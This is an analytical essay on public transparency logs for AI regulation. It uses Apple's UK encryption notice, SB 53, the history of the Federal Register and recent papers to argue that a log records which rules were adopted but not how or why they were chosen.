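Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection feature encrypts iCloud backups so that even Apple can't read them. EFF (2025) dates the British notice about the feature to January 2025. According to FIPR (2025), a briefing from a British policy research group, the notice covered Apple's users worldwide, and the law bars companies from revealing such notices even to the US Congress. The Washington Post made the notice public on 7 February. Apple then withdrew the feature for new UK users instead of building a way to read the encrypted backups.

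Apple also went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted even the existence of the case kept secret, but the tribunal's 7 April judgment in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025) allowed the parties' names and the subject of the case to be made public. Later that year the government issued a second notice, which CyberInsider says is understood to cover only British customers. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case in October 2025, after the second notice, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Apple filed another case in July 2026.

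Meanwhile the Home Office refused to confirm or deny that any notice existed. In February 2026, the UK's information regulator (ICO) decided in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* that freedom of information law allowed this refusal.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected the Home Office's argument that confirming or denying a notice would damage national security (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026). *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges did so because "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the notice. They found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers about it. The judges held one hearing in public, one without the campaign groups, and one without the groups or Apple, and produced a separate judgment for each.

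The contents of the notice remain secret for now. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, much of it in public. The judges can openly decide, among other questions, whether the government may use this power to regulate the security a company offers its customers. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* points out that the ruling doesn't oblige the government to withdraw the notice, and that British users still can't switch the feature on.

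If Apple had logged the software and settings for its encrypted backups, as it logs the software of its AI servers, the log's contents would have depended on how Apple responded to the notice.

| Apple's response | What the log would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Change the software to let the authorities in | A new version and its date, and the new code if Apple published it | The notice and who had asked for the change |
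| Withdraw the feature in the UK, as it did | A setting that switches the feature off for new British users | The reason |
| Hand over data it can already read | Nothing | Everything |

A log would have been most useful in the first case. Apple could have stayed silent about the notice, but its devices would have rejected any version missing from the log, so researchers would have had a date and a program to examine. They might still have missed a well-hidden change in a binary. Apple could have changed the check on its devices, but only through another software update, which researchers could also have studied.

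British customers did not need a log to see that Apple had switched the feature off, but they could not see why. The Record notes that Apple has not confirmed its reason and that the law would prohibit it from doing so if a notice were the cause. In that case, Apple could legally have published an honest "declared effect" but not an honest explanation.

In the last case, without the feature, Apple can read most of a user's backup, so it needs no new software to give the authorities the data they ask for. A log of software versions would look the same however often they asked.

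The inspectorate is part of a state too, so the interior ministry could bypass the inspectorate's log in similar ways. It could secretly order the developers to send their flagged accounts through another program, or order the log operator and the witnesses in the country to sign a second version of the log. Foreign witnesses would make it harder to get a second version accepted, but they could do nothing about the other program. A developer under a secrecy order could refuse only by breaking the law or leaving the country.

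However, twelve companies would have to keep the secret, and a single leak revealed Apple's order. The law could also require the government to log a salted digest of each secret order on the day it takes effect, without the company's name. Readers would learn how many orders there were and when each began, and a court could later check that nobody had rewritten the text. The Home Office would probably object even to this, since it refused for 21 months to confirm an order that newspapers had already reported.

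## What the log cannot say about how rules are chosen

If the log, its witnesses and its reviewers all work, an outsider can find out which rules the inspectorate applied on any date, and can object to a change before it takes effect. She still can't find out why the inspectorate chose those rules, because the log doesn't contain the reasons, and better cryptography would not change that.

### Two inspectorates with the same log

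Q1 asks whether any training run exceeded 10^26 operations, and the inspectorate could have chosen that threshold in different ways. It may have asked five engineers at what scale models start to show dangerous abilities, and they recommended 10^26. Or a large developer whose biggest run used 8 × 10^25 operations may have asked for that threshold, which would let it answer "no" while two competitors with bigger runs had to answer "yes", and an official agreed over lunch. If the inspectorate signs the same query file on the same morning in both cases, the log can't show which one happened.

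No reader of the log can tell the two histories apart, for the following reasons.

1. The log contains the rules that the inspectorate adopted and nothing about how it arrived at them.
2. In both histories the inspectorate adopted the same text at the same time, so the entries are identical, and so are the digests, the root and every proof.
3. Whatever a reader concludes from the log, by eye or with software, depends only on those entries.
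4. She must therefore reach the same conclusion in both histories.

Let L(h) be the log that results from history h, and let f be any method of reading logs. If L(h₁) = L(h₂), then f(L(h₁)) = f(L(h₂)), so no method can distinguish two histories that produce the same log. A hundred more witnesses would only make a reader surer that everybody has the same entries. The threshold of 10^26 operations doesn't show which history occurred either. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers usually called SB 53, uses the same threshold, so the official could cite a respectable precedent in either case.

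How the threshold was chosen matters even if 10^26 is a sensible number, because it affects how the threshold will be revised. A panel would presumably revise it when the evidence about dangerous abilities changed, while the developer will ask for a higher one when its own runs get close to the limit.

Logs of AI systems' actions have the same limit. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent may take a risky action only after independent sources have signed statements that certain conditions hold. In one example, the agent may release software only if tests cover at least 80 per cent of the code, two people have approved it and no serious security flaw remains. Anybody with access to the records can later check each decision against that policy, but the records don't show why the threshold is 80 per cent rather than 95. Salfeld-Nebgen leaves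 the choice of the right rule to the organisation. The proofs by Kroll and colleagues that an agency applied one committed rule to everybody do not settle which rule is right either.

### What is missing

The inspectorate's log lacks at least five kinds of information about the choice.

| Missing from the log | Example | What a reader might conclude if she knew |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected options | The panel preferred 10^25 and the inspectorate overruled it | The number is a concession to somebody |
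| Questions that nobody asked | Nobody suggested asking whether a developer had hidden a failed safety test | The audit avoids the most embarrassing subject |
| People consulted | Two developers commented on the draft misuse list, but no users' group did | The list reflects the developers' idea of misuse |
| Appointment of the rule-setter | The minister chose the head of the inspectorate from one developer's legal department | The developer may not need to lobby |
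| Targets of enforcement | Three developers answered "no" to Q2 and the inspectorate fined one of them | The rule is strict on paper and selective in practice |

The proposed list of runs would only partly fill the last gap, because it would record that the inspectorate put Q2 to all three developers but not their answers or what the inspectorate did about them. SB 53 has a similar gap. A violation can cost a developer up to $1 million, but only the state's Attorney General can bring the case, so readers of the developers' published documents can't tell which breaches the Attorney General has decided to ignore.

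*Brain API* (2026) describes a system that decides, under written policies, how to serve requests from AI agents. In a small test, the paper compares the system's records with the log of an ordinary checker, which accepts or rejects one proposal at a time and records the verdict. It lists six questions that an auditor might ask afterwards. An auditor could use the checker's log to answer two of them, namely whether the checker had admitted the request and why it had turned down anything it rejected. The log did not show what else the system had considered or whether an acceptable alternative had been available. Brain API's own records were enough to answer all six questions, but this means little because the same people chose the questions and designed the records. The paper's explanation of why the ordinary log falls short still applies to the inspectorate. Each entry in the ordinary log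 holds one proposal and one verdict, and an entry in the inspectorate's log holds even less, because every verdict in it is "adopted".

Questions that nobody asked are the hardest to recover, because even complete minutes would not mention them. Salfeld-Nebgen's system has a similar gap, since somebody first has to decide which actions count as high-risk, and the safeguards don't apply to the rest. The inspectorate could partly solve this by letting outsiders submit questions to the log. If a union proposed asking about hidden test failures and the inspectorate declined, the log would record the question as a rejected option, with a date.

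### Fifteen changes out of twenty

The argument about the two histories requires identical logs. Different ways of choosing often lead to different rules, and then the log provides some evidence of how a rule was chosen. Suppose a reader thinks the panel and the developer are equally likely to have chosen Q1's threshold. She also thinks a panel would have settled on exactly 10^26 in three cases out of ten, while the developer would always have asked for it. The entry should then lower her estimate that the panel chose it from 50 per cent to 23 per cent. This is weak evidence, and the figure of three in ten came from her own knowledge of panels, not from the log.

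Weak evidence adds up over a long record. Suppose the inspectorate has made 20 changes that matter to two competing developers, and 15 of them favour the same one. If each change had been equally likely to favour either, like the toss of a coin, the probability of 15 or more for that developer would be

[C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2^20 = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 2.1 per cent,

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to pick k changes out of 20. A newspaper could reasonably start asking questions on the strength of this.

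The result depends on somebody judging whom each change favours, and a few disputed judgements are enough to remove the pattern. Suppose the inspectorate adds a safety test to the list in Q2. This seems to favour the first developer, which already runs the test, over its competitor, which does not. That judgement could be disputed, because the competitor may have been about to introduce the test anyway, or the first developer may run it badly.

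| Changes judged to favour the developer, out of 20 | Probability of at least that many by chance |
|---|---|
| 15 | 2.1% |
| 14 | 5.8% |
| 13 | 13.2% |
| 12 | 25.2% |

The readers who sort the changes should therefore work separately and record their judgements before anyone adds them up.

The assumption that an honest panel would favour a developer half the time is also doubtful. Such a panel might often favour the developer with the better safety team, because that developer already does what new rules require. If it did so 65 per cent of the time, a result of 15 or more out of 20 would occur by chance about one time in four. A reader with no particular developer in mind can also search all twelve developers for a pattern. If each had an independent 2.1 per cent chance of looking favoured, the probability that at least one did would be 22 per cent.

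The probability that the inspectorate is impartial also depends on how likely favouritism was to begin with, so the 2.1 per cent figure is not that probability. Suppose a reader put the probability of favouritism at 5 per cent beforehand and thinks a biased inspectorate would side with its favourite in three changes out of four. After seeing 15 or more changes that side with the favourite, she should raise her estimate to about 61 per cent. If she had started at 1 per cent, she should raise it to 23 per cent.

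The count also leaves out every proposal that the inspectorate turned down. Suppose the first developer asked for 60 changes and got 15, while the second asked for five and got all five. The inspectorate favoured the second developer. Now suppose the first asked for 15 and got them all, while the second asked for 60 and got five. The inspectorate favoured the first developer, but the log would still show 15 changes for the first and five for the second.

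Any such count would miss two kinds of favour. A developer could request a single, very valuable change, which would count the same as an edit that saved a competitor an hour's work. And a threshold that suited the developer from version 1 would never appear as a change.

### Recording the process as well

The inspectorate could log how it decides, in a second series of entries next to the rules. The record for Q1 might look like this:

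```
decision             Q1 threshold: 10^26 operations
proposals received   10^25 (university group)
                     10^26 (developer F)
                     3 x 10^26 (developer G)
meetings             developer F, twice; developer G, once;
                     university group, none
panel                5 members (3 chosen by the minister,
                     2 by parliament)
vote                 4 to 1 for 10^26
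dissent              1 member, for 10^25 (text attached)
reason given         no dangerous ability found below 10^26
                     in the 14 models tested (list attached)
```

A reader can see that the panel chose the number developer F had asked for, and that F got two meetings while the university group got none. This doesn't prove F influenced the panel, since F may have had the best argument, but the reader now knows what to ask and whom. She can also check the panel's reason by looking for a fifteenth model that it should have tested.

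The United States built a public record of its regulations in two steps, and only the second covered how they were made. In December 1934 the Supreme Court heard two Texas oil companies challenge a law under which President Roosevelt's administration issued binding codes for whole industries. Their lawyer mentioned four oilmen who had been jailed for breaking a provision of the oil code. TIME reported that the provision was not law because, by some oversight, it was missing from the revised copy Roosevelt signed, although it appeared in the printed copies in circulation. The lawyer said he had seen only one true copy of the code, "in the hip pocket of an agent sent down to Texas from Washington". When a judge asked how many such orders and codes the government had issued in the past 15 months, its lawyer guessed several hundred. TIME reported that a single agency had issued 10,269 administrative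 orders in 1934, many of them scattered in press releases, pamphlets and office files.

The Court's decision in the case added to the pressure on the government, according to an anniversary history by the Office of the Federal Register (2006). Congress passed the Federal Register Act in July 1935, and the first issue of the Register, a daily publication for executive orders and regulations, came out the following March. A document was not valid against anyone until its agency had filed it there. But Congress defined the documents as orders, regulations, licences, notices and similar instruments that an agency had issued, so the Register started as a log of outcomes, much like the inspectorate's. It would have saved the four oilmen from prosecution under a missing rule, but they could not have learned from it who had wanted the rule.

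The second step came in 1946, when the Administrative Procedure Act required agencies to publish proposed rules and let the public comment before the final versions took effect. The Register added a section for proposals in January 1947, so readers could compare a proposal with the final rule. If the inspectorate followed this procedure and proposed 10^25 in March, received a comment from developer F in April and adopted 10^26 in June, anyone could see the order of events. They still could not see how the inspectorate had arrived at its March proposal, because the procedure starts only once an agency has a draft.

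SB 53 applies part of the idea to rules that companies write for themselves. Companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenues above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. When a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In at least four ways, these requirements fall short of what the inspectorate's log would need.

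- The developer can work under the new framework for up to a month before outsiders see it.
- The justification comes from the developer alone, which doesn't have to say what else it considered or who asked for the change.
- The developer makes the first judgement about whether a change is material.
- The law doesn't oblige it to keep earlier versions on its website, so readers have to save their own copies.

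A developer may also remove passages to protect trade secrets or security. It must then describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements, which gives the justification some weight, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

The history of SB 53 shows how much a record of the process can add. The enacted text mentions a working group that advised the state but doesn't require developers to hire auditors. An earlier California Assembly analysis describes a version that would have required a third-party audit every year from 2030, to check that developers were following their own safety protocols. The delay was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) adds that the governor had vetoed a previous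 bill, SB 1047, before he convened the working group. Another California Legislature analysis lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the sponsors of SB 53. Comparing the two versions of the bill shows that compulsory audits were dropped, but not who wanted them removed.

SB 53 also contains two procedures that the inspectorate could copy and improve. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must review the definition behind the 10^26 line and send recommendations to the state legislature. It has to consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and whether outsiders can verify who falls under the definition, but the law doesn't require a record of who said what. The law also sets out who picks the 14 members of a consortium that is to plan a public computing cluster.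 The Secretary of Government Operations chooses eight, the Speaker of the Assembly chooses three representatives of labour organisations, and a Senate committee chooses three people from groups such as consumer advocates. Anyone reading the law can see that one official appoints the majority. A similar entry in the inspectorate's log would show who appointed the rule-setter.

A record of meetings and comments may not show whether anyone listened. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) addresses this problem for AI systems used in city planning. Mushkani notes that transparency logs protect the history of files but don't represent the influence of the people who took part. The paper proposes a Participation Ledger that records who contributed, how organisers recruited them, what they consented to and whether they were paid. The ledger links each contribution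 to the change it led to, and to a test that anyone can repeat on later versions. Mushkani derived the design from the published documents of four projects. The projects involved extensive participation (one had 3,350 prompts and more than 42,000 annotations), but their documents described it mostly in narrative form and rarely allowed a reviewer to trace a contribution to a particular change. Nobody has yet tried the ledger in practice. Mushkani checked only that its data format works and sketched an evaluation for later.

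The repeatable test would suit the inspectorate. Suppose a trade union objects to entry 201 on the misuse list, which covers organising a strike, and the inspectorate removes it. The union's twenty invented conversations about industrial action could then become a permanent test, and every later version of the list would have to not count them as misuse. If an official added "seeks advice on collective work stoppages" three years later, that version would fail the test, even if nobody at the union remembered the original dispute.

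### What a fuller record costs

The argument about the two histories also applies to the new entries in a process log. Suppose developer F persuades the head of the inspectorate over lunch, and she then appoints panel members whom she expects to agree. They hold proper meetings, vote four to one and write down a reason that most of them believe. The record would match that of an honest inspectorate. Each additional kind of entry makes such a deception harder, because more people have to go along with it, but not impossible.

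The reasons are the easiest part to fake, since "to reflect technical progress" would justify any increase in the threshold. The inspectorate could log only reasons specific enough for others to check, as with the declared effects. For example, five panel members and anybody who knows the models could contradict a false statement that the panel recommended 10^26 on 3 June and tested 14 models. This makes lying riskier but doesn't reveal the motive, because an official can say something true that wasn't the actual reason for the decision.

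If every formal meeting with a developer appears in the log, a developer with something awkward to ask has a reason to telephone instead. Requiring both sides to log their contacts would expose a meeting that only one side logged. This fails if both want to hide a contact, just as investigators and a company could agree to log nothing in the court scheme by Frankle and colleagues. An employee who knows about the call may then be the only source. SB 53 protects some of these insiders. For example, a frontier developer may not retaliate against safety staff who report a violation of the law to the Attorney General. An inspectorate's officials would need the same protection for reporting a conversation that should have been logged.

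People may also become less frank. A panel member whose laboratory depends on money from developer F may hesitate to oppose it in a permanent public record. An official may not want to write that a popular safety test is useless. Publishing some of what they say would also help developers evade the rules, because a list of the questions that the inspectorate considered and dropped would show what it isn't checking. The inspectorate could publish vote totals without names and log salted digests of the minutes, with a requirement to publish the minutes and salts after two years.

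A fuller record also takes longer to read. According to the Office of the Federal Register, the Register's issue of 11 September 1946 ran to 1,094 pages, the largest until then, after agencies had to start publishing descriptions of their organisation.

These drawbacks apply to some entries more than others. A list of proposals, appointments and meetings with developers is short, and publishing it would make few people less candid except those who wanted a favour. The internal discussion among officials and panel members is longer, more sensitive and easier to stage. An inspectorate that issues five versions a year could publish the list at once and seal the discussion for a fixed period. This wouldn't expose a fake reason, but readers could tell a developer that got all 15 of its requests from one that got 15 out of 60.

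### Discipline or legitimacy

Supporters of publishing the history of the rules expect it to restrain rule writers. An official who wants to lower the floor in Q3 knows that a dated, signed entry will permanently link the inspectorate to the decision, and that its critics will have a copy. Eichner and colleagues, who rely on outsiders to detect a bad access policy, add that checking a program against a policy means little unless the policy also matches what users expect, which the log cannot establish.

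The Federal Register offers some evidence for the restraining effect. In 1954 a US appeals court ruled that an agency could not enforce an unpublished rule, even against someone who knew about it. During the Second World War, when the number of documents in the Register more than doubled in two years, trade journals telephoned every day to ask what agencies had filed for the next issue, and others sent typists to copy documents before they were printed. People do read rules carefully when the rules cost them money. But these were businesses reading rules about business, whereas many of the people under Q3 don't know that they are in the data.

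A public log may restrain inspectorates more than its entries can show. Suppose the head of the inspectorate wanted to send answers to the police but gave up the idea because of the headlines it would cause. Her log would be the same as if the idea had never come up. A researcher would have to look elsewhere, for instance by comparing the internal drafts of inspectorates that publish their rules with the drafts of those that don't.

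The critics doubt the link between seeing a system and controlling it. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) trace the idea that observing a system makes it possible to hold it accountable, and list ten limitations of that idea when applied to algorithms. They draw on earlier work to distinguish soft accountability, where an institution has to answer for what it did, from hard accountability, where others can also punish it or claim compensation. They also point out that visibility has often served the powerful. In eighteenth-century New York, the "lantern laws" made enslaved people carry lamps after dark if no white person was with them. Ananny and Crawford would hold a system accountable by examining how its people, institutions and machines connect, rather than by looking inside the machine. For the inspectorate, this would mean asking who appointed its head and what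 the interior ministry does with the counts before reading any audit code. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* is blunter and argues that algorithmic transparency "creates false hope" and hides the real politics.

On this view, a public log could make matters worse by lending authority to a choice that no outsider took part in. A minister could tell parliament that the rules had been public since March and nobody had objected. Publication protects people against hidden rules, but it also removes the excuse of not knowing the published ones. In 1947 the US Supreme Court decided that a regulation binds everybody once it is in the Federal Register, including people who have never heard of it and suffer hardship as a result.

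Later writers have narrowed the criticism. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, accept that an organisation can share all its code and documents without becoming transparent, if the relevant audience doesn't understand them. They conclude that algorithms can't be held to account without a critical audience, which supports paying reviewers rather than giving up on publication. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, is also wary of relying on reviewers, because it leaves citizens dependent on experts. She asks for explanations that help the public scrutinise how officials use their power. For version 4, that would be a plain sentence about what the interior ministry intends to do with the counts, which citizens could judge without reading code.

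If readers who object can only complain, the log gives soft accountability at best, and the minister's remark to parliament is a real danger. If developers can refuse an unapproved version and an independent reviewer can block it, silence during the waiting period means somewhat more, but it still doesn't show that the people in the data agreed.

The log restrains changes to the rules, because each change produces an entry that somebody can oppose. But it gives unearned authority mainly to version 1, which the inspectorate wrote before anybody was watching and which serves as the baseline for every later comparison. Over ten years, a log could protect users from a wider Q3 and also make 10^26 look like a natural boundary rather than a choice. The inspectorate could reduce this risk by publishing version 1 as a proposal open to comments and giving it an end date, perhaps three years away.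 It would then have to defend the 10^26 line again in public, against people who had seen how the first three years of answers were used.
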